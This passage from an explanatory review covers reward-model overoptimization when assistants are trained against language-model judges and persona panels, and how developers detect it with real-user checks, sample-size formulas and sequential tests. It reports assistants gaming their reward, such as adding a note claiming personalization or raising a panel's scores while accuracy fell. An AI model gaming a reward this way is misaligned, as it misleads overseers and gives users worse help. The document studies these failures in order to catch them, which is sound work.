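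*Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) instead describes a panel of personas representing different people that evaluates user interfaces, with each persona's rating based on documented evidence about that persona. Such a panel might estimate how opinions vary among users, but it doesn't reduce the error about Maria. The panel was used only for evaluation, not as a training reward.

### Training against panels of language models

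Two studies from 2026 trained models against panels of language model judges without personas. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models evaluated solutions to school maths problems, and their combined score was the reward. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the panel's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as had happened with a single evaluator. The problems had known answers, so the evidence for this failure does not depend on a gold judge's opinion.

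Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had more success. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, with judges scoring the answers against rubrics. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge. They then gave more weight to more confident judges, based on the probabilities each judge assigned to possible scores, and left replies on which the judges strongly disagreed out of the training update. This version did better than training with any single judge on both HealthBench and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers.

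Dropping replies on which judges disagree is similar to uncertainty-weighted scoring. It would remove the garden reply with scores of 5, 6, 6, 9 and 10. A reply that every judge overrates would stay in the training data, so this method should help most with quirks that only some judges have.

### Judges that write critiques

An assistant can't tell from a single number what was wrong with its reply. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge trained to read the question, the user's profile and the reply, and then suggest improvements. The judge also scores helpfulness, personalization and naturalness from −5 to +5. The reward is 0.35 × helpfulness + 0.40 × personalization + 0.25 × naturalness, so a reply to Maria with scores of 3, 4 and 1 would earn 2.9.

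The assistant then revises its reply using the critique, and the judge scores the revision too. PPO trains on the original replies and a sample of the revised ones. The assistant can therefore learn from a reply that fixes a specific fault, even if it might rarely have written such a reply without the critique.

Zhu and colleagues developed the method after an assistant clearly overoptimized an ordinary reward model trained on pairs of better and worse replies. The assistant learned to add a note saying that its answer took the user's background into account, which raised the reward substantially but did little to improve the reply. In another case, an assistant recommending restaurants near a robotics exhibition mentioned the user's Tesla and compared the atmosphere to "the precision of the servo motor systems". The critique recommended removing both the mention and the comparison.

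The researchers compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter assistant with GPT-4o. The win rates are statistically corrected for length, since model graders tend to favor longer replies.

| Reward in training | Win rate against GPT-4o | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 51.8% | 995 |
| Judge that writes critiques | 59.5% | 409 |
| Same judge, plus revised replies | 64.1% | 447 |

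Most of the gain came from changing the judge. On a fixed test, however, the two kinds of judge were almost equally accurate (80.6% against 78.7% at the same size). With only 300 test questions, the 4.6 points from adding revised replies could be due to chance. In the paper's main comparison, the full method beat ordinary PPO by about 11 points with the 7-billion-parameter assistant and by a similar margin with a 14-billion-parameter one.

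Selecting revised replies for training by their scores lowered the win rate. When Zhu and colleagues trained on half of the revised replies, a random half gave a win rate of 64.1%, the highest-scoring half 57.0%, and the half with the largest improvements in score 53.7%. They attribute this to the value of including bad examples. Another possible explanation is that selecting by score optimized more strongly for the judge's quirks, but the experiment does not separate the two.

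Models did almost all of the grading. GPT-4o selected the preference pairs, GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques the judge learned from, and GPT-4.1 decided the win rates. To check GPT-4.1, three human experts rated a sample. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.71 against 0.70), which supports using it in place of outside readers. But the experts were not the users in the profiles, so the study doesn't show whether those users would have preferred the new replies.

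## Checking with real users during optimization

The best KL penalty, the best number of drafts and the correlation in the chi-squared bound all depend on how real users rate the replies. A real-user check collects those ratings during optimization, by having people compare successive versions of the assistant. It has four steps:

1. Save versions of the assistant at rising KL divergence, such as 1, 3, 8 and 20.
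2. Let real users chat with a saved version and the starting assistant side by side, without labels and in random positions, and have them choose the better reply at each turn.
3. Have the judge choose between the same pairs of replies, which puts its opinion on the same scale as the users'.
4. Plot both win rates against KL divergence. If the users' line flattens or falls while the judge's keeps rising, go back to the version that users liked best. Then either stop there or retrain the judge.

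Suppose a check with 800 independent choices per version gives these (invented) results:

| KL divergence | Judge prefers the new version | Users prefer the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 56% |
| 3 | 76% | 59% |
| 8 | 88% | 58% |
| 20 | 95% | 51% |

The judge's win rate is higher than the users' throughout, which isn't a concern in itself because training raised this judge's scores in particular. The warning sign appears at a divergence of 20, where the users' win rate falls by seven points while the judge's rises by seven. Each of the users' win rates has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the data don't show whether users prefer the second version or the third. The developer might as well keep the second, which has drifted less.

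In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained versions of a summarizer against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and human labelers compared each version's summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, the labelers' preferences fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were negatively correlated. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers compared snapshots of an assistant taken during training. The assistant improved, but the crowdworkers' ratings again differed from the reward model's predictions.

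### How many choices a check needs

If the new version's true win rate is p, the number of independent choices needed to tell it from 50% is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)² = 1.96 / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two equally good options.

| True win rate | Choices needed |
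|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 58% | about 310 |
| 70% | about 50 |

Several choices by one person provide less evidence than the same number from different people, because someone who likes an assistant's style at the first turn will probably like it at the third. If each person makes m choices and any two of those choices have a correlation of c, the developer needs 1 + (m − 1) × c times as many choices as if each came from a different person. With five choices per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4. Detecting a 55% win rate then takes about 1,100 choices from 220 people, and detecting 58% takes about 430 choices from 86 people. Suh and colleagues had at least 90 people and 450 choices for each pair of assistants. They calculated their margins of error by resampling whole conversations, which allows for this correlation.

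Finding the version users like most is harder than finding an improvement. Suppose one version wins 58% of comparisons against the starting assistant and the next wins 55%. Showing that the second is worse by comparing those win rates would take about 8,600 user choices in total. If preferences add up in the way that chess ratings assume, the earlier version would win about 53% of direct comparisons with the later one, and detecting that preference would take about 2,100 choices. Once a version has clearly beaten the starting assistant, comparing later versions with the best one so far is therefore more efficient.

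Picking the best of several versions also tends to overestimate the winner's win rate. If five versions are equally good and each gets 780 choices, the highest observed win rate will be about two percentage points too high on average. Measuring the winner again on a fresh set of choices removes this bias.

### When each judge plays a different person

At three ratings a month, Maria would take about 22 years to make 780 choices. The developer can instead pool users, use better statistics to reduce the number of choices needed, or settle for a narrower question about Maria.

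In pooling, each user compares versions optimized against a judge with that user's persona, and the developer combines everyone's choices. The result shows whether personal judges help on average, but not whether a particular user's judge helps that user, and it can hide harm to a minority. If 90% of users prefer the new version 60% of the time and the other 10% prefer it only 30% of the time, the pooled win rate is still 57%. With 780 choices, the smaller group contributes about 78, which is enough to detect a drop that large if the developer knows which users to group together. A group of 2%, like the vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' experiment, would contribute about 16.

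A judge's predictions can slightly reduce the number of human choices needed in a pooled check. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a family of methods that combine a small sample of human choices with a model's predictions for many more pairs. These methods multiply the judge's win rate across all the pairs by a weight, then add a correction. The correction is the average, over the pairs that people also judged, of the human choice minus the judge's choice multiplied by the same weight.

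In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2's choices matched 68.3% of human choices on Chatbot Arena. If people and the judge each choose each assistant about half the time, the correlation between their choices is 0.37. Giving the judge full weight would make the estimate of human preference less precise than using human choices alone. With the best weight, 0.37, the number of human choices needed falls by about 13%, from 780 to 680. A judge that matched human choices 90% of the time would reduce the number to about 280.

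These savings shrink as training proceeds. A judge that prefers the new version 95% of the time makes nearly the same prediction for every pair, so it reveals little about which pairs users will decide differently. The correction still keeps the estimate accurate, as long as the human choices are collected on the current version.

Sequential testing requires even fewer user choices. In its simplest form, devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, each choice for the new version adds ln(0.55/0.50) ≈ 0.095 to a running total, and each choice against it adds ln(0.45/0.50) ≈ −0.105. The developer accepts the version when the total reaches 3.47 and rejects it at −1.58. On average, the test ends after about 490 choices if the true win rate is 55%, 290 if it is 50%, and 105 if the new version is worse, with a win rate of 45%. Sequential testing therefore suits checks meant mainly to catch harm early.

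The rule has to allow for repeated looks at the data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that an ordinary test no longer controls the false-alarm rate if the developer decides when to stop after seeing the results. A test that remains valid at every look has a stricter threshold. On nine neighboring pairs of models, it left five undecided, compared with four for an ordinary test. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of efficient evaluation, adds that close comparisons may still need nearly the full sample.

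With Maria's choices alone, it is feasible to test only whether her judge can predict them. If the judge is right 70% of the time, about 50 choices are enough to show that it isn't guessing. If it is right 54% of the time, as Ryan and colleagues' large model was with only a persona, the test needs about 1,200. Both replies in each pair should come from the same version of the assistant. Otherwise, a judge that nearly always favors the newer version will agree with Maria about as often as she favors that version, and the test will again measure her preference between versions, which takes more choices. It is reasonable to use choices pooled across users to decide when to stop optimizing, and Maria's own choices to decide whether she should have a personal judge.

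### Forecasting the gain before training

Choi and colleagues turned their law for gentle optimization into a forecasting method called PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion). The developer collects at least two human ratings for each of a few hundred replies, has the judge score the same replies, and uses both sets of scores to estimate A (the initial gain) and B (the bend in the curve). The forecast is A√d + Bd. In their example, a developer with 300 rated replies is deciding whether to generate 1,000 candidates and optimize over them. If each reply already has one rating, adding the second requires 300 more human ratings.

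To test the method, they estimated A and B from 30% of the items in existing collections of human ratings and predicted the gain on the other 70%, repeating the split 50 times. The table shows the average results at d = 0.10. The scales differ between rows.

| Texts | Judge | Actual gain | Error of the forecast | Error using A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | One human rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
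| Summaries | GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Translations | One human rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories | One human rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The errors are between 4% and 17% of the actual gain. The largest is for GPT-4o, the only language model judge in the table. The gains come from giving more weight to existing texts with high scores, so no assistant produced new text.

Choi and colleagues checked divergences only up to 0.10, and almost all practical optimization exceeds that. Best-of-n stayed within this range in only four of 2,101 combinations of dataset, judge and number of drafts (from 2 to 64). All four were best-of-2 with a judge that gave more than 85% of the items the same top score, which leaves little to select on. A developer could stay within the range by applying best-of-2 to a random half of the messages, for a divergence of about 0.04, but would get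 only half the gain.

The forecast poorly predicted the gain from actual training. Choi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to a divergence of about 0.04 and measured the gain with a separate reward model. The gain was 0.021, half of what ideal reweighting would give at the same divergence. The forecast was off by 0.017 on average, hardly better than forecasting no gain.

PACE is also a poor fit for personal judges. Choi and colleagues say that a new judge, judge prompt or human target requires recalibration. Every persona is a new prompt with a new target, so Maria would have to rate a few hundred replies herself, most of them twice. PACE is more useful for screening a general judge before a developer trains against it. If A is close to zero, optimizing against that judge is unlikely to help anyone.

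### Cheaper warnings from other simulators

A developer can also test the assistant with simulated users that were not used in training. This test revealed only part of the problem with Suh and colleagues' role-play-trained assistant. A large drop in the score is therefore a good reason to run a real-user check, though one may still be needed after a small drop.

Developers can audit a simulator before they train with it. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100, covering how a simulator writes, how often the agent succeeds with it, and how it rates the agent. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best of the 31 simulators scored 76.0. Developers who want to use a simulator as a judge should check the rating component separately.

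Mixing simulators can bring the training conversations a little closer to real ones. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with real WildChat users. A language model described the user's behavior in each conversation, such as how they made requests and reacted to replies. The researchers then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across them. Two sets of real users had a gap of 0.03 on coding conversations and 0.02 on writing, where 0 means identical distributions.

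| Simulated user | Gap, coding | Gap, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b (fine-tuned on WildChat) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | 0.251 | 0.401 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| Gemma-4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.346 | 0.572 |

In the mixtures, a randomly chosen model played the user in each conversation. Pairs with different habits did as well as or slightly better than their better member, but pairing the similar Gemma and Claude models made the results worse. Even the best mixtures closed only a small part of the gap. UserLM-8b's figures may be too favorable because its training data overlaps with the test conversations. Mehri and colleagues measured only the users' messages and did not train an assistant on any mixture, so they did not test mixtures as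 judges.

### Refreshing the judge as the assistant changes

When users' scores and the judge's scores diverge, the developer can retrain the judge on people's choices between the assistant's latest replies. An old judge stops being enough because replies become harder to tell apart as the assistant improves. In a 2022 paper on helpful and harmless assistants, the final reward model correctly predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices between replies from early models, 70% between replies selected by best-of-n, and 67% between replies from assistants already trained with reinforcement learning, even though it had trained on all three kinds.

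The same work includes the best human evidence for refreshing. The researchers trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' replies and another on the same number, drawn equally from the three kinds. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter assistant against each, with identical settings. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant whose reward model had learned from the newer replies, which can't be explained by the amount of data. Some developers made refreshing routine. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), one team typically collected new comparisons from crowdworkers every week.

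Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how to organize the rounds, using a larger reward model as the gold judge. In each of four rounds, they labeled 1,000 prompts, retrained the judge and retrained the assistant. Training the judge on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero at high KL divergence, but it stayed positive after they refreshed the judge with new labels. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

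Starting each round of training from the original assistant was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest version, an assistant that had overoptimized in the second round did not recover, even though its judge had improved. A developer who notices a decline should therefore go back to an earlier version before training against the new judge.

All of these judges learned general preferences from thousands of comparisons, but a judge with Maria's persona would have only a handful to learn from. Adding a person's earlier choices to the judge's prompt helped in Ryan and colleagues' tests. However, *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that adding examples worked poorly compared with a statistical correction fitted to a few human ratings. That paper studied general ratings, so it's unclear which approach would work better for one person.

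The simulated user that writes the messages can also go out of date. *MIMESIS* keeps its simulator frozen while the agent trains. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator on conversations with the updated assistant, or starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and running them for only a few turns, but they tested neither. Whichever part the developer updates, the users and prompts in the next check should differ from those in the new training data. Otherwise, the check will partly measure how well the judge has memorized that data.

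### Cost, privacy, raters and lasting benefit

Suh and colleagues paid each participant $10 for about 40 minutes. At that rate, paying the 220 people needed to detect a 55% win rate would cost $2,200 per version, or $8,800 for four versions, before the recruiting site's fees. That is a lot for a small research group but little for a company with millions of users. Each of Suh and colleagues' training runs already took about 600 GPU-hours.

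Privacy is a harder constraint for personal judges. Suh and colleagues chose writing tasks partly to keep personal information out of the study. They told participants not to enter any, collected no names or IP addresses, and promised to delete the recruitment site's identifiers within 30 days. Such rules exclude the questions on which Maria most needs a good answer, such as one about a patient's medication. A check on her real conversations would be more relevant, but it would need her consent and tighter control over who can read them. Asking strangers to judge on her behalf would expose her history, and they wouldn't know her tastes.

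Tired raters mostly make a check less sensitive. If one choice in five is random, a true win rate of 55% shows up as 54%, and detecting it takes about 1,200 choices instead of 780. Short sessions help, as does showing raters a few pairs twice with the positions swapped to check their consistency. Perfect consistency is too much to expect, since the researchers in the 2020 summarization study agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons.

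Biases that raters share do more damage, because extra raters don't remove them. In the summarization study, training had made the summaries longer, and the labelers' preference for them shrank by about five percentage points when the researchers controlled for length. The largest model's summaries still won about 65% of the time. The reward model was more biased toward length than the labelers were. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. A developer can also control for length by checking whether the new version still wins among pairs of replies of similar length.

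The most serious objection is that users may be satisfied with an assistant that doesn't help them, as the shoppers in *RLHS* were at first. Users' immediate choices can show that the judge no longer predicts what people like. But if the same false reassurance pleases both the judge and the users, approval from both will rise together and the check will miss the problem.

Asking users again later partly solves the problem. Maria could rate a reply when she reads it and again a week later, when she knows whether the greenhouse heater worked. The developer can also have an expert check claims that have a verifiable answer, such as a drug dose, regardless of what Maria thought of the reply. A week is a long wait when a training run like Suh and colleagues' takes about three days, so the developer could use immediate choices to decide which versions to keep and the later ratings to decide which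 one to release.
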